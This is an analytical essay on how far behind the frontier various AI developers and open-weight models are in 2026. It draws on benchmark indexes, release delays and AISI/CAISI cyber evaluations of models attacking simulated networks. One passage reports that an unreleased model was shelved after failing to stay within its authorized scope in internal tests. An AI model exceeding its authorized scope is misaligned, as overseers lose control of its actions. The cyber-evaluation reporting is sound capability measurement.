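xAI had once been much closer. When it released Grok 4 in July 2025, the model was 0.6 points behind the leader, o3-pro, and 84 days behind o3. A year later, Grok 4.5 was almost nine points behind Fable 5, and Grok 4.6 recovered only part of that. Meta moved the other way. Its Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, was nearly 12 points behind the best model of the time, and Muse Spark 1.2 brought that down to about seven. Both companies also trail Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 in July 2026, so two of the largest American developers were behind a Chinese open-weight model.

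The table includes Google because, by the time the data end on September 1, it had gone more than nine months without setting a record. In August 2026 its best released model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was more than five months behind on the ECI, yet about eleven weeks later Google led the Artificial Analysis index. The change of index may explain some of that jump. Flash is also Google's cheaper line, so the August model was probably a poor guide to what Google could build.

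### What released models hide

These are all release dates, and companies have working models before they release them. Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, compared with about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true difference could be much larger.

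Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. By then, partner organizations were already using it to find and fix software bugs, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic first released a model of this class to the public on June 9, with Claude Fable 5. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* places that model in Anthropic's "Mythos" tier, above the Opus line, previously the company's best. The release was partial because Fable 5 passes restricted queries to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

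| Date | Who had access to a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic and METR, which tested an early version |
| April 2026 | Selected partners as well, by the time of Anthropic's announcement |
| June 9, 2026 | Paying customers, through Claude Fable 5 with restrictions |

The public release came between 70 and 100 days after METR's test, depending on the exact day in March. Anthropic must have had the model before METR could test it, so the full delay was at least this long. That minimum is about as long as the median of 104 days that another company took to match an OpenAI record. Delays before release can therefore be as long as the leads measured from release dates.

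A delay doesn't automatically mean that the published lead is wrong, because rivals have delays too. The relation is

internal lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

where the public lead is the time between the two companies' releases of models at the same level, and each delay is the time between having such a model internally and releasing it. If both companies hold their models back for equally long, the delays cancel out and the public lead is correct. If only the leader holds back, its true lead is longer than it looks. If only the follower does, the lead is shorter, or the follower may really be ahead.

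Spring 2026 may have been such a reversal. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23 and Anthropic released Fable 5, which scored about the same, on June 9, so OpenAI's public lead was 47 days. If the early Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic reached that level by March 31 at the latest, at least 23 days before OpenAI's release. In that case, OpenAI was first internally only if it had GPT-5.5 Pro for more than 23 days before releasing it. Epoch's data include results from a pre-release version, so OpenAI had the model for some time before release, but the data don't show how long. It is also uncertain whether the early Mythos Preview matched Fable 5, because Epoch lists it without an ECI score and Anthropic could have improved the model between March and June.

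OpenAI also had a delay of at least 27 days with GPT-6 Astra. On August 7 it warned that the unreleased model might have critical cyber capabilities, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (August 2026). The rollout began on September 3.

Some models never reach the public. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored below the older GPT-6 Astra on the October 27 ranking. Over the next two weeks, Google and then Anthropic took first place. OpenAI may have had a better model than either of them in those weeks, but outsiders can't tell without a score for GPT-6.1 Astra. A model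 that exceeds its instructions would also be less useful to its owner than its test scores imply.

OpenAI also has an unreleased model that it uses for mathematics. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), it published 722 manuscripts that the model wrote, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI cautions that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The checked proofs are good evidence that in October OpenAI had mathematical ability that its customers could not buy. They are much weaker evidence of a general lead, because GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics while trailing Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

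Outsiders can check indirectly for large hidden leads. If a company had held back a model far better than anything on the market, its release should have pushed the ECI record well above trend. Fable 5 came out after a wait of at least ten weeks, but its score of 162.5 was half a point above Epoch AI's trend line at the time, or about two weeks' progress. Astra's 166 was less than a point above the line, although that score comes from a later edition. So neither release shows that its developer had been hiding a model many months ahead of the market's usual pace.

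The check can't detect a delay that is normal across the industry, because Epoch fitted the trend line to released models, including Fable 5. If every leading company routinely waited three months to release its models, the public record would look just as smooth, but all of them would be three months further along than it shows. A company could also release a weaker version and keep the better one for itself. A model that stays inside the company, as OpenAI's mathematics model had by October, has no release to compare with the trend.

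## How far behind are the best open-weight models, and why do estimates differ?

Published estimates put the best open-weight models anywhere from two months to a year behind the best closed ones. These are the main estimates since 2024:

| Method | Date | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's study of how long open-weight models took to match closed ones | 2024 | Models up to 2024 | About a year |
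| Epoch AI's ECI average | October 2025 | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch AI's ECI average | May 2026 | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule (8 points) |
| Threshold crossing on 9 public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4–6 months |
| Threshold crossing on 8 private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | Best open-weight models | 8–10 months |
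| CAISI's IRT scale | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI's IRT scale | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka's count on the Progress Index | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

The 2024 figure comes from TIME's account of Epoch AI's study. CAISI gave no lag in months for GLM-5.2, so the six-month figure was calculated. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released 187 days earlier. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, and its results apply here because both of these Chinese models are open-weight.

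### How the gap changed from 2023 to 2026

Open-weight models were furthest behind in 2023 and 2024, when it took about 16 months for anyone to release one as good as GPT-4. The gap then shrank quickly. Measured by threshold crossing, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The public and private benchmarks have no tests in common but show the same pattern, so a quirk of a few tests is unlikely to explain the trend. Counting only Chinese open-weight models gives nearly the same result back to mid-2024. Before then, Chinese models were notably further behind than open-weight models as a whole.

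Epoch AI's average gap also rose, from three months to four. The increase looks larger in the comparisons Epoch used to illustrate the gap. In October 2025, it compared the gap to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released less than four months apart. In May 2026, it compared the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart.

Epoch's average lag of three months for 2023 to 2025 is hard to reconcile with its earlier finding of about a year, since the periods overlap. The two results probably measure different things. The 2024 study measured how long open-weight models took to match particular closed models. If Epoch calculated the later average as it did for 2026, that average measures the age of the newest closed model that the data cannot distinguish from the best open-weight one.

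In two series based on Artificial Analysis data, the best open-weight models have not fallen further behind since January 2025. Raschka puts the lag on release day at 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. In yaroslavvb's series, the gap peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months.

That 9.8-month peak, which comes from pairing V3 with Claude 3 Opus, is probably an artifact. yaroslavvb scored every model on the June 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests are so hard that models from 2023 and 2024 bunch together near the bottom. yaroslavvb warns that their order is noisy and leaves out the small model Solar Mini because the index implausibly ranked it above stronger open-weight models of its time. In Epoch's October 2025 data, V3 has 132 points and Claude 3 Opus only 127. The first closed models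 to score above V3 in that data are OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, from September 12, 2024, which would put V3 three and a half months behind.

Both series also record the gap on the day an open-weight model comes out, when the gap is smallest, while Epoch averages over every day. yaroslavvb counts 23 new open-weight leaders from 2023 to June 2026, or roughly one every two months. The time gap grows between releases, so averaging over all days adds about a month. This explains part of the difference in level between the estimates, but not why some rose after January 2025 and others fell.

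American open-weight models are further behind than Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one on the Progress Index, was 175 days behind the closed frontier when its weights were released on December 1, 2026. A company or government office that relied on open-weight models but couldn't use Chinese ones would therefore have been about three months behind those that could use Kimi K3.1 Pro.

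### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind, or eight?

The sharpest disagreement is about DeepSeek's V4 Pro. According to the results in DeepSeek's technical report, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI concluded that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI also tested Opus 4.6, so its own scores offer a check on DeepSeek's claim.

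| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | −14 |
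| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 |

CAISI's tests support DeepSeek's claim in science and mathematics, but V4 is 14 to 17 points behind on the last three benchmarks, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. A developer can look good without falsifying anything by reporting only the tests on which its model does well.

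The secrecy of some tests explains part of the pattern. PortBench is private, and ARC-AGI-2's test set is semi-private, so a few outside parties may have seen the tasks. But CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of 285 hacking challenges, is public, and V4 did badly on it too. Perhaps DeepSeek put less effort into this kind of task, or had no reason to tune V4 to a test it didn't plan to report.

The same pattern appeared two months later with GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. The table shows how far behind each model was at release, with the closed model used for comparison in parentheses.

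| Evaluator | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | About 2 months (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) | 3 weeks to 2 months, coding only (Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7) |
| yaroslavvb, on the Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) |
| CAISI | About 8 months (GPT-5) | About 6 months (GPT-5.2) |

Artificial Analysis's own estimate falls in between. In a talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, the company compared V4 Pro to Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which were four to five months old when V4 came out. It put the usual lag of open-weight models since mid-2023 at roughly three to nine months.

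### How far do the objections to CAISI's method hold?

The strongest objection to CAISI's method is that it weights subjects equally, even though abstract reasoning had only one benchmark, which produced V4's largest shortfall against Opus 4.6. The GLM-5.2 assessment had no such benchmark, so it gives some idea of the effect. On the eight benchmarks used for both models, GLM-5.2 scored seven points higher than V4 on the hacking challenges and within about two points of it on the rest. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 and V4 to GPT-5, which is four months older. The missing benchmark may explain some of that difference, but CAISI also added a cyber benchmark that it had not used for V4.

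Another objection is that CAISI's scores don't match those of other evaluators. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-2, reports 85 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 69 for Opus 4.6, compared with 79 and 63 in CAISI's table. CAISI averages over tasks differently, and it says its SWE-Bench Verified scores also tend to be low, probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits. This has little effect on the estimated lag, because CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores are about six points lower for both American models, which leaves the difference between them the same. CAISI would overestimate the lag only if its setup lowered V4's scores more than its rivals', for example because V4 ran out of tokens more often. CAISI allowed each model a million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges but doesn't say how often any model reached the limit.

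V4's cyber score is also an estimate, since CAISI ran only some of the challenges and used the IRT model to fill in the rest. When CAISI republished the comparison in July, it still gave 32 percent with no margin of error.

V4 may not have been the best open-weight model at the time. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives V4 52 points on the company's index as of April 30, 2026, behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro, which both had 54. CAISI made the narrower claim that V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. The eight-month estimate therefore applies to V4, and the lag for open-weight models as a group could have been somewhat shorter.

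Epoch AI's headline estimate is four months and CAISI's is eight, but Epoch's scores fit CAISI's result better than this difference suggests. Kimi K2.6, released the same week as V4, scores between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI, so it was five to eight and a half months behind at release. CAISI's estimate for V4 is near the top of this range. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from Epoch's lenient rule for counting a closed model as matched.

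### Public and private benchmarks

CAISI's findings for V4 fit a wider pattern. In spring 2026, open-weight models were an estimated four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, based on when models crossed about 110 score thresholds.

The usual explanation is that developers of open-weight models train more toward public tests. If a developer checks every version of its model against a public benchmark and keeps only the changes that raise the score, the model will over time become better at that benchmark than at similar work. Test questions and answers also spread across the web, and a developer that doesn't filter its training data can include them by accident. Keeping a benchmark private makes both less likely. Both can happen at closed developers too, but those developers may depend less on benchmark scores because they have more paying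 customers, whose work shows them where a model fails.

Comparing the two groups of benchmarks doesn't isolate this effect, because they also test different skills. Open-weight models have the longest lag in reasoning, and all three reasoning benchmarks in the comparison are private. That lag could be long because the tests are private, or because open-weight models are worse at reasoning.

PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified are a fairer comparison because both test software engineering. The open-weight GLM-5.2 is 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench, which is private, but only 6 behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public. However, GPT-5.5 is unusually good at PortBench. It scores 17 points higher than Claude Opus 4.8, another closed model, on that test but 6 points lower on SWE-Bench Verified. Measured against Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind on PortBench and 12 behind on SWE-Bench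 Verified. Its gap is still larger on the private test, but by 7 points rather than the 30 measured against GPT-5.5.

Some private benchmarks may also favor closed models. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. When ARC Prize tests a closed model, the semi-private tasks pass through the developer's servers. If either kind of exposure has raised closed models' scores, those models crossed the thresholds too early, and the gap measured on private benchmarks is too long. The difference between public and private benchmarks is good evidence that public ones understate how far behind open-weight models are, but it doesn't show that they understate it by exactly four months.

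### Hosting can make open-weight models look worse

Many companies host open-weight models for paying customers, and some run them badly. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured the resulting loss in performance by comparing commercial hosts with its own servers, where it ran the official weights according to each developer's instructions. The tests covered calling software tools, scientific reasoning and finding facts in long documents.

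For GLM-5.2, the worst hosts got at most half the reference score on the science questions, because they cut the model off before it finished reasoning. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22 percent on tool calling, compared with 37 percent for the reference. Hosts also quantize models, storing the weights with less precision to save money, and sometimes introduce bugs. In August 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) had already described surprising differences between hosts running gpt-oss-120b on the same mathematics competition.

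Private benchmarks are particularly exposed to this problem. Their owners don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's servers, so some use outside hosts that promise not to keep any data. If those hosts degrade the model, the measured gap grows, so the private-benchmark estimate of eight to ten months could be too long.

Hosting can't explain CAISI's results, though. CAISI ran V4 and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers it controlled, using the developers' recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA-Diamond score for V4 and Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks. Hosting also affects some models less than others. Most hosts of V4 Pro matched the reference in Artificial Analysis' tests, so even an evaluator using an outside host would probably have measured V4 correctly.

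### Artificial Analysis rebuilds its index

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its index to prevent gaming. In Version 5, released on October 27, benchmarks with private questions or withheld answers made up 60 percent of the total score. Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader widened from 3 points to 12.

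The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 but whose weights Moonshot did not release until November 4. The best models with public weights on October 27 were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, with 32 points each, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 therefore led the best downloadable models by 26 points until Kimi's weights were released eight days later.

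IT之家 attributes the wider gap to the replacement of public questions with private ones and to the greater weight on long practical tasks. The first explanation fits the results for individual benchmarks only partly, because two benchmarks that Artificial Analysis lists as public in its description of its methods could together account for more than half of the 12-point gap. The report singles out both for their large gaps. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, makes up 10 percent of the index. Opus 5.5 got 68 percent on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro got 37, which adds about 3 points to the overall gap. Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research tasks, makes up 15 percent. GPT-6 Astra had the top score there with 63 percent, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 34. Opus 5.5 can't have scored higher than Astra, so this benchmark adds at most a little over 4 points.

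Open-weight models also did fairly well on FrontierCode 2.0, one of the most important private benchmarks. Models must change the code of real open-source projects, and they get no credit if a change fails any essential check. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 28 and 25.5 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kimi K3.1 Pro also had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public benchmark.

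So the gap on a benchmark depends on more than whether its questions are private. Terminal-Bench-Science was new, so developers had had little time to train for it, even if they could read the questions. It was also far from saturated, which left room for the best models to pull ahead. The change of index is still informative. The same models were scored on both versions, so their 3-point gap on the old one was partly due to which tests it contained.

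The index's gap moved a great deal during the rest of 2026 too:

| Date and version | Best model | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, v4.0 | GPT-5.2, 51 | GLM-4.7, 42 | 9 points |
| April 30, v4.0 | GPT-5.5, 60 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | 6 points |
| June 16, v4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M3, 44 | 16 points |
| June 17, v4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | GLM-5.2, 51 | 9 points |
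| July 17 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | Kimi K3, 57 | 3 points |
| October 27, v5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 points |
| November, v5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 points |

The January scores come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and Fable 5.2's score comes from PYMNTS. The gap changes partly because new models are released. GLM-5.2 narrowed it from 16 points to 9 in a day, and Kimi K3 narrowed it to 3 a month later (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap also changes when the index is revised. GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 8 points in April and by 11 in June, when Artificial Analysis (2026) was using version 4.1, although neither model had changed. A single reading of this index is therefore a poor guide to how far behind open-weight models usually are.

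### How can 3 percent and eight months both be right?

In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between American and Chinese models at 3 percent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had similarly scored 2.8 percent below Anthropic's best model on LiveBench in September. But on the Artificial Analysis index, which was rebuilt in October, an updated version of the same DeepSeek model scored 45 percent below Claude Opus 5.5.

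A percentage gap depends on where the scale's zero is set, which is arbitrary on many indexes. On the ECI, a model scoring 150 is 5 percent behind a leader scoring 158. Epoch AI could just as well have set every score 100 points lower. The same 8-point gap would then be 14 percent of the leader's 58, but the lag in months would not change.

Benchmarks scored from 0 to 100 percent have a fixed zero but also a ceiling, so when the leader already solves almost everything, a follower can't be many points behind unless it performs quite badly. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI measured 96 percent for GPT-5.5 and 90 percent for V4 Pro. The gap is only about 6 points, but V4 Pro makes about two and a half times as many mistakes. V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 are one point apart on the same test but 199 points apart on CAISI's combined scale, which is equivalent to between three and four months of progress at the American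 frontier.

This is why claims of near parity between China and the United States can coexist with a lag of many months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which makes such a claim, also warns that evaluations are falling behind the progress they are meant to measure and that the reliability of benchmarks is increasingly in doubt. If the tests are close to saturated, scores will converge even when the models' abilities haven't. A small percentage gap is useful to a customer because it means the cheaper model will do almost as well on tasks like those in the test, but it is a poor guide to harder tasks, where the leader's advantage is larger.

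### Which estimate to use

The best-supported estimate for the first half of 2026 is that the best open-weight models were five to eight months behind. This range includes Epoch AI's stricter estimate of six months and both of CAISI's results. The shorter estimates from that period either resolve uncertainty in favor of open-weight models, as Epoch's four-month estimate does, or depend heavily on public tests. The estimate of eight to ten months from private benchmarks may be too long because of poor hosting and the mix of skills tested.

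There is less evidence for the end of the year. Raschka's 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro is a single count on one index, with no independent test like CAISI's to compare it with. CAISI put V4 Pro almost six months further behind than yaroslavvb did, and GLM-5.2 almost three months further. Adding the same differences to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64 days at release gives about five to eight months. That is a rough guess, because Raschka uses a newer index than yaroslavvb did and Kimi K3.1 Pro may be less tuned to public tests than its predecessors. A reasonable estimate for December 2026 is therefore that the best open-weight model is three to eight months behind the best closed one. The gap is likely to be nearer three months for competition mathematics and other work that resembles public benchmarks, and nearer eight for unfamiliar tasks.

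## How long does a lead in cyber capability last?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. Hacking ability is easier to test than most abilities, because an attack on a simulated network either works or fails. A lead in hacking also has the clearest practical use. A company that builds a capable model first can let defenders use it to search their own software for weaknesses before anyone can download an equivalent model and run it without safeguards.

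### AISI's short tasks and its simulated network

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested each model on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Every task tests a particular skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A data analyst could do the easiest tasks, while the hardest eight require more than ten years' experience in security. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

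AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model for cyber work. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on this test. The published range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

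AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, partly because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It is also hard to tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. An attack that runs without human help needs both abilities, so the reason matters less there. But an experienced person could do the planning and leave single steps to the model, and the four-month gap on the short tasks is probably the better guide to that kind of use.

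### Do the other estimates agree?

CAISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities were similar to Opus 4.6's. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber than in overall capability, where CAISI's results put it about six months behind.

The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the results look much worse for open-weight models. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which is based on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, which the best models achieved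 on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

These are score gaps between K3 and the best models of July 2026, so they don't contradict a time gap of four to seven months. UK AISI / CAISI gave no lag in months for K3, but other scores allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.5, released in April, had scored 41 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier assessment, so K3 was below the April frontier. But it was above GLM-5.2, which CAISI had matched to Opus 4.6 from February. That places K3 between the closed models of February and those of April, or three to six months behind as of July 27, when its weights were due. The estimate can't be more precise, because GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score was 21 percent in one assessment and 24 percent in the other.

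Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the longest recent estimate, using a version of the ECI restricted to cyber benchmarks. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on that index, matching the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Whether this agrees with AISI's results depends on the date from which those months are counted. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and planned to release the weights two weeks later. Counting back from August gives January or February, the time of Opus 4.6, which AISI and CAISI had already matched to the older GLM-5.2. Counting back from mid-October gives March or April, which would put GLM-5.3 about five months behind at release and fit both institutes' results well.

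| Open-weight model | Test | Closed models at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | The Last Ones | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At least 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
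| Kimi K3 | ExploitBench | Between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | 3–6 months (calculated) |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber version of the ECI | Frontier 6–7 months earlier | 5–7 months, depending on the start of the count |

The estimates differ by no more than two or three months when each is measured against a particular closed model. An earlier estimate by Lyptus Research is in the same range, with open models trailing by about 5.7 months on 291 offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

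Two tests by private companies in November 2026 suggest a smaller gap, although neither measures it in months. Vals, which evaluates AI models, had models break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved customers, met 81 percent of the objectives and a DeepSeek model met 73 percent, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. In the harder scenario, where a model had to get through one company's network to reach another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. The gap was larger on the longer task, as it had been for GLM-5.2.

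In the other test, by the security firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted flaws and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, matching or beating all five closed models. A Security built the test sites for this study, so no developer could have trained on them. But the closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* names two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither was its developer's best. The result is therefore weak evidence of how far DeepSeek and GLM are from the frontier.

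### Will the next lead be as short?

AISI doesn't predict whether the gap will keep shrinking. By July 2026, open-weight models had caught up with closed models from February. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever measured, and it could not know whether open-weight models would match a large jump as quickly as they had matched smaller ones.

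Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April. K3 completed it in July, but in only one of ten attempts. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting GLM-5.3 as dangerous. However, CAISI had also found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the forward-looking gap for the April jump was less than five months.

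The lag can also shrink in months while the difference in ability grows. In April, AISI estimated that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months, down from eight, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. The 2025 lag of six to ten months equals 0.75 to 1.25 doublings at the older pace, while the 2026 lag of four to seven months equals 1 to 1.75 doublings at the newer one. If what doubles is the length of task a model can complete, closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open-weight models could in 2025, and 2 to 3.4 times as long in 2026. Even if open-weight models fell further behind in ability, defenders had less time to prepare for them.

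Closed models have since improved again. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a harder simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

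The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were responding, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may still have been more secure than many real ones.

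Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cited AISI's work for a lag of four to six months and concluded that open models will probably have GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that lag would end between January and March 2027. Haigh's wider window is sensible because the forecast depends on followers repeating this jump as quickly as they repeated earlier ones.

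### What did defenders do with the time?

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general sale because of the model's hacking ability. It scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Project Glasswing program gave access to selected defenders, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, but barred Chinese firms.

OpenAI also reserves its strongest cyber models for approved users. It expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber program in April. By August its Daybreak program had two tiers, and partners in the higher one got a more advanced cyber model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). TrustedSec, a security testing firm, announced in October that it had joined OpenAI's network of defenders. In November OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and named Mozilla,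 Palo Alto Networks and Cisco among its users.

Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models was much shorter than its lead over open-weight ones. GPT-5.5, also released in April, scored 71 percent on CAISI's collection of hacking challenges, compared with 66 percent for Mythos Preview. Defenders' head start therefore depended on OpenAI's safeguards as well as Anthropic's decision to restrict its own model.

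An article in Lawfare questions how much such restrictions can achieve, since freely available models are already very useful for some kinds of attack. It cites an evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, which was competitive with closed models on structured security tasks in early 2026. But Kimi 2.5 was weaker at finding and exploiting new flaws, the ability that set Mythos Preview apart.

Defenders in Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws were fixed. The British government reported that two pilot projects using frontier AI helped it identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

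A post reproduced by Mediafax gives better evidence of Glasswing's effect. It compares 13 American member firms with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The member firms each disclosed an average of 29 flaws a month before they got Mythos Preview and about 65 afterward, an increase of roughly 120 percent. The number of these flaws found by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month to 32. Outside researchers who had looked for flaws in these firms' software to earn rewards moved on to other companies' products, so some of the benefit may have spread beyond the program.

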